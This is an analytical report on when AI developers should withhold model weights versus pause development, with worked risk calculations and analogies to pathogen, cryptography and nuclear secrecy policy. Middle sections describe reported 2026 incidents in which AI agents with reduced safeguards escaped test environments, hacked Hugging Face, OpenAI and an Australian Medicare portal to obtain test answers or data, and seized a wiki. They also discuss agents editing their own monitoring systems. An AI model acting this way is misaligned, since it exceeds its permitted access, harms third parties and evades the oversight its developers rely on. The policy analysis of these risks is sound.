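The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a manual on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates this with a government that preserves a forest for now and later learns whether it is valuable, for instance because of the genetic information in its plants. Preserving the forest is worth 320 in total if it is valuable and 60 if it is not, while clearing it is worth 140 in either case. A government that has promised to preserve the forest forever therefore gets 320 or 60. One that waits before deciding gets 320 or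 140, because it can still clear the forest if it turns out not to be valuable. A government that cleared the forest at the start can never get the 320.

Quasi-option value, loosely called option value, is the extra value of waiting over the better of the two immediate commitments. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, at least one choice is irreversible, and waiting brings useful information.

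The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) argues in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that when regulators do not know how likely or how large an irreversible harm is, they should be willing to pay something to keep the ability to prevent it later. He adds that the harm must also be serious, since losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but does not call for special precautions.

Sunstein's earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), has a separate principle for catastrophes from the one for irreversible harm. The distinction is useful here because the size of a possible disaster is a reason for caution in both development and release, so only a difference in reversibility is a reason to be stricter about release.

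### A worked example

Suppose a company has trained a model and does not know whether it is dangerous. It can act now or wait a year for better tests, which will settle the question. If the model proves safe, the company will then go ahead.

- *q* is the chance that the model is dangerous.
- *H* = 1,200 is the harm if dangerous weights spread.
- *B* = 6 is the benefit of acting now instead of waiting a year, in the same units as the harm.
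- *s* is the chance that withheld weights leak during that year.

If the company publishes the weights now, it gains *B* and causes an expected harm of *qH*. Publishing therefore pays if

*q* < *B*/*H* = 6/1,200 = 0.5%.

If the company keeps the weights and continues development, it also gains *B*, but a dangerous model now causes the harm only if the weights leak. The expected harm is *qsH*, so continuing pays if

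*q* < *B*/(*sH*).

| Chance of a leak in the year (*s*) | Publish only if *q* is below | Continue development only if *q* is below | Development limit divided by release limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.5% | 25% | 50 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |
| 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1 |

The development limit is 1/*s* times the release limit. If the model has a 3% chance of being dangerous, a company with a 2% risk of a leak may continue developing it but should not publish it. A company with a 50% risk of a leak should pause development as well. The two limits therefore get closer as security gets worse, and they are equal if a leak is certain.

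Meta first gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model case by case, and someone leaked them within a week. Seger and colleagues expected such leaks to be frequent because the files are small and easy to share. But Meta had given those weights to outsiders, so this leak is better evidence about limited deployment than about models that stay inside a company.

The factor of 1/*s* applies whatever the size of *H*, which nobody knows, but it assumes that publishing now and continuing development now are equally valuable. If publishing is worth *B*ᵣ and continuing development is worth *B*ᵈ, the development limit is (*B*ᵈ/*B*ᵣ) × (1/*s*) times the release limit. With a 2% risk of leaks, publishing would have to be 50 times as valuable as a year of development for the two limits to be equal. With a 50% risk, it would only have to be twice as valuable. So the argument for two thresholds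 is strong for a company with good security but rather weak for one without it.

The example also leaves out any harm that a model causes inside the company without a leak, which would lower the development limit.

A company may also do this calculation with its own losses and gains instead of society's. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, points out that a private developer counts only the share of the harm that it bears. If that share is a tenth, the company's release limit rises from 0.5% to 5%. With a 2% risk of leaks, its development limit rises to 250%, so it would never pause, even if it were sure the model was dangerous. The ratio between the limits is still 50, but both are far too high.

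### How much a year of waiting teaches

Real tests will miss some dangerous models. Let *d* be the chance that the new tests expose a dangerous model. If they miss it, the company publishes the model a year later and the harm happens anyway. Waiting therefore prevents an expected harm of only *qdH*, so publishing now is better if *q* < *B*/(*dH*). The release limit rises from 0.5% to 1% if the tests catch half of all dangerous models, and to 5% if they catch a tenth.

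If the tests would catch nothing, option value gives no reason to wait. The company might still decide never to publish because the expected harm exceeds the benefits, but that would be an ordinary judgement about harm, which it could make today.

Defences as well as tests can improve during the wait. If defences do improve, as Thinking Machines Lab expects, *H* falls, and waiting can be worthwhile even if the company learns nothing new about the model. To know whether it had been worthwhile, the company would have to check that defenders had repaired their systems.

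Option value can also be small. The OECD chapter describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions such as how to value the forests' benefits to other countries. Similarly, a developer that gets *H* wrong by a factor of ten will put its release limit in the wrong place, however carefully it accounts for the value of waiting.

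### What waiting can lose for good

Holding a model back can also cause irreversible losses. Sunstein raises a similar objection to his own principle. He notes that restricting fossil fuels may encourage nuclear power, which has its own irreversible risks, and that companies can't recover the money they spend on cutting emissions. When either choice can cause irreversible losses, the advice to keep one's options open does not settle which option to keep.

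The most serious permanent harm from not releasing models may be the concentration of power that Zuckerberg warns about, which could be hard to undo because those who had such power could use it to keep it. There are smaller harms as well. Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire hosted models, after which other scientists can't repeat the experiments that used them. They also acknowledge that their own framework for assessing risk leaves out the harm from not releasing a model.

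The calculation can include these losses. If a year's delay in publishing causes a loss of 60 instead of 6, the release limit rises from 0.5% to 5%. The development limit stays at 25% if the risk of leaks is 2% and the extra loss comes only from not publishing. The release limit is then still stricter, but by a factor of 5 instead of 50.

How much of the benefit the public can get without the weights also matters. Seger and colleagues suggest giving researchers and auditors special access, releasing models in stages, and involving the public in decisions about AI. If these measures work, delaying release withholds only the benefits they can't provide. They would do more for a scientist who needs to examine a model than for a country that doesn't want to depend on a foreign company.

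Delaying one model's release by a year is unlikely to give anyone lasting control over AI, but routinely withholding every strong model might. The option-value argument supports a delay much better than routine withholding, because the point of keeping a choice open is to make it later. A developer that relies on this argument should therefore set a date to review its decision and say what evidence would lead it to release the weights.

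### When someone else will publish an equal model

A company that withholds a model cannot stop its competitors from publishing one. Özcan and colleagues point out that one developer may release, after minimal evaluation, a model that another considers too dangerous to publish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones. For cybersecurity, Commey cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute of a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. After a year, a company's decision to withhold a model may no longer matter, because others may have released comparable ones.

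Suppose there is a 60% chance that an equally capable model will come out so soon that withholding this one prevents nothing. The expected harm from spreading dangerous weights falls from 1,200 to 480, and the release limit rises from 0.5% to 1.25%. But a leak would also add less harm, so with a 2% risk of leaks the development limit rises from 25% to 62.5%, which is still 50 times the release limit. Marginal risk is thus a reason to raise both thresholds, but not to bring them closer together.

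The prospect that people will soon be able to download an equal model may not be a reason to raise the release threshold, because they would also gain less from this one. If the benefit of release also falls by 60%, the threshold returns to 0.5%.

### Defenders who need the weights

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems, Hugging Face used AI to investigate the attack. Its staff first tried hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, so it sent no stolen passwords or other sensitive data outside the company.

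This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they can run themselves, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models, since GLM-5.2 was already public and was good enough. Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep an approved but unpublished model on their own servers, or that hosted services could have an emergency mode for people whose identity they have checked. Both would help a power company or a national security agency, but they would do less for the volunteers who maintain much of the world's open-source software, unless those volunteers were specifically included.

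The wider objection is that withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get a similar one. A hostile government may be able to steal the weights or train its own model, while a small hospital has to wait. In Commey's formula, if a group obtains substitutes at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). This is the share of the model's usefulness that publication adds for that group.

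In the paper's illustrative rates, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After a year, publication adds 39% of the model's full usefulness for these attackers and 50% for defenders. Comparing these two groups seems to favour publishing, but publication adds nearly 100% for amateur criminals, who have almost no other way to get such a model. The objection is therefore strong if governments are the main threat and weak if the main threat is people who could not otherwise attempt an attack.

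Commey compares four policies: keeping a model hosted, giving defenders early access before publishing it, publishing it at once with safeguards, and publishing it with few safeguards. With the paper's standard values, early access ranks first. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, immediate publication with safeguards ranks first 43.6% of the time, early access 31.3%, hosting 18.3% and publication with few safeguards 6.8%. These are not probabilities, because Commey chose the ranges without data, and with wider ranges hosting ranks first 32.3% of the time. But immediate publication with safeguards often ranks first even though the calculation includes a penalty for irreversibility, so irreversibility does not decide the matter by itself.

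Early access works only if defenders act on it quickly. Let μ be the yearly rate at which they turn access into working protection, and *T* the length of their head start in years. The chance that they finish before the attackers find a substitute and before the head start ends is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)*T*)).

With the standard values, μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. If defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would hardly help. A developer that withholds a model to help defenders should therefore measure how fast they are repairing their systems, because the delay achieves very little if they are not.

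Seger and colleagues doubt that openness will favour defenders. When a programmer finds a flaw in open-source software, others can usually fix it and distribute the repair. Flaws in AI models are harder to fix, and people who want to exploit them will keep the old version. Kapoor and colleagues were more optimistic about cybersecurity. In early 2024 they judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, because defenders could run the same searches and had better access to their own systems. They explicitly assumed that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved. Models can now find and exploit unknown flaws in hardened software, so developers can no longer rely on that assumption.

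### Copying a hosted model through its answers

A developer can lose control of a model's abilities without losing the weights. In distillation, someone trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this and that the Trump administration has promised to crack down on Chinese companies that do it to American models. Zuckerberg defends distillation, arguing that people should be free to learn from anything they can observe.

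Distillation makes a hosted release partly irreversible, because closing the service does not remove a competitor's copy. In the worked example, suppose outsiders have an 18% chance of copying the dangerous abilities through distillation during the year, on top of the 2% chance of a leak. The total risk of spread is then about 20%, and hosting the model is worthwhile if *q* is below 6/(0.2 × 1,200) = 2.5%. This limit is stricter than the 25% limit for internal development but looser than the 0.5% limit for publication.

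The objection therefore supports a separate threshold for hosted release, but does not weaken the case for being stricter about open weights. The 18% may also be too high for the most dangerous abilities, because a developer can refuse to answer questions that would teach a copy those abilities and can block accounts that request suspiciously many answers. Outsiders have no answers to copy from a model used only internally.

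### From a probability to a tier

The worked example gives its limits as probabilities, but developers sort models into tiers such as "High" and "Critical". These tiers are based on what a model can do, which is a poor guide to how likely it is to cause a disaster. Commey notes that two equally capable models can warrant different release decisions, for instance because attackers could easily replace one but not the other.

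It would also be very hard to show that *q* is below 0.5%. Suppose a company has released 100 models and none has led to a disaster. At the usual 95% confidence level, this record is compatible with a true rate as high as about 3%, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 5%. The next model will probably be more capable than the previous hundred, so even a longer record might not apply to it.

Developers can deal with some of this uncertainty by requiring proof that a model is safe. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra when it could not rule out that the model was Critical. A company can apply the same rule to open weights, without calculating *q*, by refusing to publish them whenever it can't rule out the danger. Even if the estimates are poor, the release threshold should still be lower than the development threshold, because the same uncertainty about the model affects both decisions.

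The estimates matter more for how far apart the tiers should be. If *q* rises tenfold with each new generation of models, a factor of 50 between the limits corresponds to about 1.7 generations. A company with a 2% risk of leaks could then expect at least one generation that it may develop but not release. With a 50% risk of leaks, the factor of 2 corresponds to only 0.3 generations, and one new model could easily jump from below both limits to above both. Such a company has to decide before training its next model whether it could keep the weights safe, because it can't count on a warning period in which it only has to withhold its models.

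## Harms that can occur before release, and how wide the gap should be

A company that never releases a model still needs a development threshold if the model could do serious harm from inside the company. METR explains that developers promise to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before they have safeguards for it. Since 2025 OpenAI has required safeguards for Critical models during development "irrespective of deployment plans". The worked example above covered only one such harm, a leak of the weights. But employees can also misuse a model, an AI agent can act outside its intended environment, and AI can speed up AI research until the company no longer knows what its newest models can do.

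### How a model can do harm without a release

Of the harms that can occur before release, theft is the most similar to publication. But a government that steals a model will probably keep it to itself, so the worked example, which treats every leak as public, overstates the harm from espionage. The AI safety organisation Apollo Research says in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that spies might also take the model's design and training methods, which would help them build the next one. Or they might leave the weights in place and secretly run their own jobs on the company's computers.

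Employees may have access to a more dangerous version of the model than customers get. Apollo Research notes that companies experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. A rogue employee could misuse such a model directly, or tamper with the training of the next one so that it and its successors stay loyal to that employee. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could do this, but also the number who could notice it. In one of Apollo Research's two main scenarios, a small group uses its privileged access to accumulate power without anyone outside finding out. Reserving a dangerous model for a few executives could make that outcome more likely.

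An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps, can cause harm even if everyone involved means well. Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* points out that a company might let its internal agents read and change its code, or even the systems that train and monitor them. The company also has less commercial reason to make these agents safe, because customers don't see them. Apollo Research admitted that much of this was speculation, since companies published so little about their internal use of AI.

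Faster AI research is dangerous even if no model misbehaves, because testing can fall behind. Suppose a company needs eight weeks to test a model thoroughly. If it builds a new model every six months, it finishes testing long before the next model arrives. If AI systems do so much of the research that a new model arrives every four weeks, the company always has about two models that it has not finished testing. A misaligned model could make this worse by influencing its successors.

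Meta includes this in its framework as one way of losing control. It would judge progress to be substantially faster than in the past if AI models reached the top of at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of the benchmarks' publication. That is a rather late and indirect sign. A company could more easily count the models its staff use that have not yet been through the full set of tests.

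### What OpenAI's agents did in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that the company never intended to release. It had reduced their safeguards so that refusals would not hide what they could do. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models, without being told to attack Hugging Face, left the test environment and broke into its systems to get the solutions to the test.

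The models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. OpenAI found that they had also used four accounts on other online services.

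This was a serious break-in, but it fell far short of the mass deaths or enormous losses that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent. It also did not meet Meta's definition of loss of control, which requires that people be unable to regain control. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the prototype afterwards.

OpenAI said the "primary lesson" was that the safety and security of models must keep pace with their capabilities. In its later technical report, it admitted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (Fortune, 2026). By October, OpenAI was arguing more broadly, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, that the incident and others like it show a need for stronger standards across the industry. This argument suits OpenAI because it spreads the responsibility, but it has some basis, since Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their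 models hacked real systems during tests before release.

An incident in Australia did less damage but is more worrying in one respect, because the agent's task had nothing to do with hacking. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on June 19 the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Like the models in the Hugging Face case, the agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public product.

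*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent accessed both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that "at this stage" the government did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). OpenAI's own review found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

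OpenAI did not record the incident until August, during a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. It told the Australian government on September 10, almost twelve weeks after the break-in. On July 24, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had published a notice about the Hugging Face incident, apparently unaware that another OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system five weeks earlier.

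Outsiders may not know of every such case. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that companies often fix problems with public products because other people can see them, but that the public has no such view of internal use. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, only after Reuters reported it.

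Evidence also suggests that a cautious internal trial can work as intended. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that the company gave to a limited group of staff. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI suspended access and used the failures to design new tests. It could not have suspended access if the weights had been published, so the trial supports having a gap. But the trial also suggests that a company can't rely on the tests it runs before staff begin to use a model.

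The Hugging Face case poses a harder problem for designing thresholds. To decide whether a model is safe to publish, a developer has to test what it can do without safeguards. The release threshold depends on these tests, but they are among the riskiest things the developer does before release. The developer therefore needs strong containment before testing begins, and can't wait for the results to show whether the model has crossed the development threshold.

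### Adding harm from inside to the worked example

In the worked example, a company could continue development if the chance *q* that its model was dangerous was below *B*/(*sH*), where the benefit *B* was 6, the harm *H* was 1,200 and *s* was the chance of a leak.

Let *a* be the chance that a dangerous model causes equally serious harm from inside the company during that year, without any leak. Adding the two chances together, which slightly overstates the total, gives an expected harm of *q*(*s* + *a*)*H*. Continuing development then pays if

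*q* < *B*/((*s* + *a*)*H*).

With *s* = 2% and *a* = 8%, the development limit is 6/(0.10 × 1,200) = 5%, down from 25% without *a*. The release limit remains 0.5%, so the development limit is now 10 times as high instead of 50.

Better protection against theft achieves little in this situation. Making theft impossible would raise the development limit only from 5% to 6.25%, whereas halving *a* would raise it to about 8.3%.

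Monitoring could help more, although it slows the work down. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing a model needs, so the same computers do five sixths of the work. Suppose *B* falls from 6 to 5 as a result, and the monitoring cuts *a* from 8% to 2%. The limit is then 5/(0.04 × 1,200), or about 10%. Even with the slower work, the company could continue with a model twice as likely to be dangerous.

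The 8% is invented, and the two incidents do not show the true figure, because neither caused harm on the scale of *H*. If accidents inside a company usually did only a tenth as much harm as leaked weights, the limit would be 6/(0.02 × 1,200 + 0.08 × 120), or about 18%. Every known accident has done much less harm than that, but this is only weak evidence about more capable models. The agents in the two incidents were after test answers and spending data, and they would have done more damage with the same access if they had pursued a more destructive goal.

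The narrower gap also gives less warning. If *q* rises tenfold with each generation of models, as assumed earlier, a factor of 10 between the thresholds leaves one generation that the company may develop but not release. A company with two untested generations could then cross both thresholds before it finished testing the earlier generation.

### Why misuse needs many people and accidents need many runs

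Misuse requires someone who wants to cause a disaster and could do it with the model's help. If one person in a million meets both conditions, a company with 5,000 employees has about a 0.5% chance of employing such a person. If three million people download the model, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them meets both conditions. The real difference could be smaller, since someone with bad intentions might seek a job at the company, or larger, since the company knows who its employees are and can record what they do. Either way, keeping the model inside the company excludes nearly everyone who might misuse it.

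Keeping a model internal reduces the risk of accidents much less, because a single bad run can cause one and developers run their own models on an enormous scale. If one run in a billion led to serious harm, three billion independent runs would carry the same 95% chance of at least one disaster, even if no customer ever used the model.

This helps explain why Meta considers loss of control about as likely in internal deployment as after release. Even that view may understate the problem, because OpenAI's agents escaped during evaluation or training, which Meta would class as development.

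The table applies the same *B* and *H* to four imaginary models. Its second and third columns give the chance that a dangerous model causes a disaster within the year.

| Model | If published | If kept inside | Release limit | Development limit | Development limit divided by release limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous only in biology | Almost certain | 2.5% (theft 2%, insiders 0.5%) | 0.5% | 20% | 40 |
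| Dangerous because of its hacking ability | Almost certain | 10% (theft 2%, agents 8%) | 0.5% | 5% | 10 |
| Dangerous only through autonomy | 20% | 20% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1 |
| Dangerous only in biology, at a company with weak security | Almost certain | 50.5% (theft 50%, insiders 0.5%) | 0.5% | 1% | 2 |

Hacking falls between biology and autonomy because criminals can use it against other people and an agent can use it to escape its test environment. A company therefore has less room to keep developing a strong hacking model than one that is dangerous only in biology.

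### A model dangerous only in biology

A wide gap is easiest to justify for a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon but does not act on its own, because someone still has to obtain materials and do the laboratory work. While the weights stay private, the main dangers are therefore theft and misuse by staff, and the company can reduce both by limiting who may use the version without refusals. It can still study the model, use it for vaccine research and perhaps host it with filters.

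Meta is right to define its critical tier in biology partly by theft, internal use and autonomous action, because the wide gap is justified only if all three are unlikely. A model may also pose several risks, and the company should stay below the development limit for each, even if the gap for one of them is wide. Suppose the company puts the chance that its model is dangerous at 10% for biology and 4% for autonomy. The model is well below the 20% development limit for biology but above the 2.5% limit for autonomy, so the company should pause.

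### A model dangerous only through autonomy

The argument from irreversibility is much weaker for a model that is of little use to criminals but might pursue harmful goals of its own. If the model permanently escapes its developer's control, the developer loses the choice it was trying to keep open, even if it never published the weights.

Some gap may still be justified, because a company can monitor every run and shut down every copy, while many people who download a model won't monitor it at all. If good containment cut the chance of disaster inside the company from 20% to 5%, the development limit would rise to 10%, four times the release limit. But the company has to show that its containment works before it can use the higher limit. OpenAI could not have shown this for the unmonitored model that broke into Hugging Face.

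Internal use can be riskier than a hosted service. A customer might use the model to plan a holiday, while the company lets the same model edit the code that trains the next model. The company should set stricter conditions for the internal task, even though only a few employees are involved. It makes more sense to base these conditions on what an agent may access and change than on whether its user is a customer or an employee.

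Meta has published illustrative standards for how a model should behave once it reaches certain levels of ability. They require a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. These standards look lenient for a model that a company might run billions of times. Such tests are designed to provoke bad behaviour, so a 50% score does not mean the model misbehaves in half of its ordinary work. Meta also considers other evidence. Still, a model that barely met these standards would need very good containment.

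### A developer with weak security

With weak security, the gap between the two limits nearly closes even for biology, because the development limit falls to 1% while the release limit stays as strict as before. A company in this position should stop work on the model until it has improved its security, rather than publish it on the grounds that the weights will probably leak anyway.

Meta argues that tight limits on access can keep the wider team from working on the model. The company must then either restrict access and accept slower research, or pause development.

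A company could also have good security against outsiders but not against its own model. When OpenAI's agents read secrets from its internal systems, they obtained information that could help an attacker get further in. With a strong hacking model, *s* and *a* are linked, because an agent that breaks through the company's defences may also make the weights easier to steal. The company would have to re-estimate its risk of theft for each more capable model, even if its security had not changed.

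## What biology, cryptography and nuclear secrecy show about permitting research and restricting its spread

Long before AI developers wrote release thresholds, governments and scientists let dangerous work go ahead while limiting who could have the results. The table lists four such cases from other fields and one early case from AI.

| Case | Allowed | Restricted | Who decided | Did the restriction hold? |
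|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu experiments, 2011–2012 | Making the virus spread between mammals | Publishing the full methods | US officials and two journals, on a board's advice; the Dutch government for one paper | For about six months |
| Encryption, 1970s–1990s | Inventing and using codes inside the US | Exporting encryption software without a licence | The State Department, later the Commerce Department | Partly for commercial products, hardly at all for the ideas |
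| Nuclear weapon design, since 1946 | Weapons research in government laboratories | Giving design information to people without clearance | The Atomic Energy Commission, later the Department of Energy | The basic idea of the hydrogen bomb became public in 1979, but few countries have the weapon |
| Smallpox virus, since the 1980s | Approved research in two laboratories | Keeping the live virus anywhere else | The World Health Organization (WHO) and its member states | Mostly, as far as anyone knows |
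| GPT-2, 2019 | Training the model and publishing smaller versions | Publishing the largest version | OpenAI | For six months, until outsiders published a similar model |

### Bird flu: from editing papers to reviewing experiments

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin reported that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Both teams had already submitted papers to journals when the US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, what to do. The board had no legal power over publication (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using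 Pathogens*).

In December 2011 the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. People involved called this a first, according to CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*.

This plan required a way to give the missing details to the flu researchers and health officials who needed them. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) explains that the journals would consider redacting the papers only if there were such a way, and that the government had not found one by March 2012. One obstacle was export control law, which CTV News reported would have made sharing the withheld data impossible. It also reported that one board member said the board would have preferred to stick with redaction.

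At the end of March the board reversed itself, voting unanimously to publish a revised version of Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought the revised papers would not help anyone misuse the research in the near future. One of the authors had clarified that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers put it directly into the nose or windpipe. New field data also suggested that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains. The board also feared that secrecy would damage international cooperation on flu.

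The six dissenters thought Fouchier's data were "immediately and directly enabling". They also doubted the benefit, because existing surveillance could not detect a highly transmissible strain before it spread. The reversal therefore does not prove that the first advice was wrong. By then the board had better evidence about the danger, but it had also lost the compromise it originally wanted.

The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence before publishing. He at first refused to apply, risking up to six years in prison, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He eventually applied and received the licence, and both papers had appeared by the end of June 2012. A Dutch court upheld the licence requirement in 2013, but an appeals court annulled that ruling in 2015 because Fouchier already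 had his licence. The appeals court did not decide whether a government may require a licence for publishing science.

All of this came late, after the experiments were done. An expert panel had looked closely at laboratory safety beforehand, but one member recalled that the danger of misuse "didn't really surface" (Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*). Concern grew only after Fouchier presented his results at a meeting in September 2011. The board concluded that such problems should be identified early in the research, before a paper is ready to print.

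US policy then moved in that direction. In March 2012 the government told its funding agencies to screen proposals involving any of 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. Epstein notes that this rule would have covered the bird flu studies. After several accidents at government laboratories in 2014, the White House paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

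In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services replaced its pause with a review before funding. The potential benefits had to justify the risks, the question had to be one that no safer method could answer, and the new pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic. The last condition ruled out creating a threat that would otherwise be unlikely to exist.

The department reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of a third, and rejected the fourth. But in a survey of biosafety professionals that Epstein describes, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or the review missed most of the work it was meant to cover.

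A May 2024 policy combined the rules for dangerous pathogens with those for other research open to misuse. Epstein criticised it for dropping the condition that the pathogen be a credible natural or man-made threat. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025, but the day before, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) found it unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime. The replacement arrived on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late.

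The United States Government's (2026) new policy bans federal funding for experiments that have a substantial risk of making a pathogen more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the result could seriously harm society. If an experiment only might have such a result, an independent body must review it before an agency funds it. Researchers who find that their work may have exceeded these limits must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. The policy says journals "could consider" stricter review of risky papers. In 2011 officials argued about papers on experiments that had already been done, but now the government mainly decides whether to fund the experiments.

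Earlier review has drawbacks too. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban covers broad categories of research the country needs to deal with infectious diseases, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Even some scientists who want tighter rules fear that the vague wording will confuse people about what the government will fund (SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026)).

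### Encryption: a book could leave the country but a disk could not

Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had little competition from universities. When academics began to publish good ciphers, an NSA employee warned a professional society in 1977 that the academics might be breaking arms export law. In 1981 a study group of academics and officials proposed a compromise in which researchers would show their papers to the NSA before publishing, and the agency could ask for changes but not insist on them.

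This voluntary system worked only if everyone who had a copy of a paper cooperated. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle that described two new ciphers. The NSA asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But one of the paper's reviewers gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it online.

For software, the government could restrict exports by law. It classed encryption programs as munitions, so nobody could send one abroad without a licence, and posting a program on the internet counted as export. In 1994 the State Department ruled that a textbook with printed source code could leave the country but a disk with the same code could not. The distinction had some logic, because a disk is ready to use, while someone has to type in or scan the code from a book. But supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, exported its code as printed books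 and scanned them in Europe.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The government required him to register as an arms dealer and get a licence first, so he sued. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules were unconstitutional, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000 before the rehearing. Bernstein's suit had helped to defeat the controls, but it left no binding appeals ruling. In April 2000, a different appeals court ruled in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

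The export controls worked better on companies, which sold their products openly. For much of the 1990s, American firms sold web browsers abroad with deliberately weak encryption. This left foreign customers less secure, and in 2015, years after the rule had ended, researchers showed that attackers could still force some modern browsers and websites to use the old export-grade keys.

### Nuclear weapons: secret from birth

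Under the US Atomic Energy Acts of 1946 and 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Lawyers call this "born secret". The government pays for the research, decides who may see it, and declassifies what it no longer considers dangerous.

In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from public documents, interviews and visits to weapons plants. When *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article, the government sued. Judge Robert Warren barred publication that March. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would violate the magazine's freedom of speech, but wrongly allowing it could lead to nuclear annihilation. His reasoning resembles the argument that developers should withhold model weights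 because a release cannot be undone.

The ban lasted about six months. During the case, a researcher found secret reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library. In September, a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by an amateur historian that contained much of the information in Morland's article. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in November. No higher court has decided whether the born-secret rule is constitutional.

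Yet no private group has built a hydrogen bomb. In an experiment that began in 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory had young physicists with no weapons experience try to design a simpler atomic bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design. But they had no plutonium, and making it takes reactors and chemical plants that are expensive and hard to hide. Secrecy about designs may have slowed some countries, but control of the material probably did more to keep the weapons rare.

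### Smallpox: two laboratories and an outside approver

After the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their stocks of the virus or handed them over. Since the 1980s only two laboratories have officially held it, one in the United States and one in Russia. A WHO committee set up in 1999 reviews proposed experiments with the live virus, and WHO inspectors visit both sites. Neither laboratory can approve its own research, whereas AI companies approve theirs.

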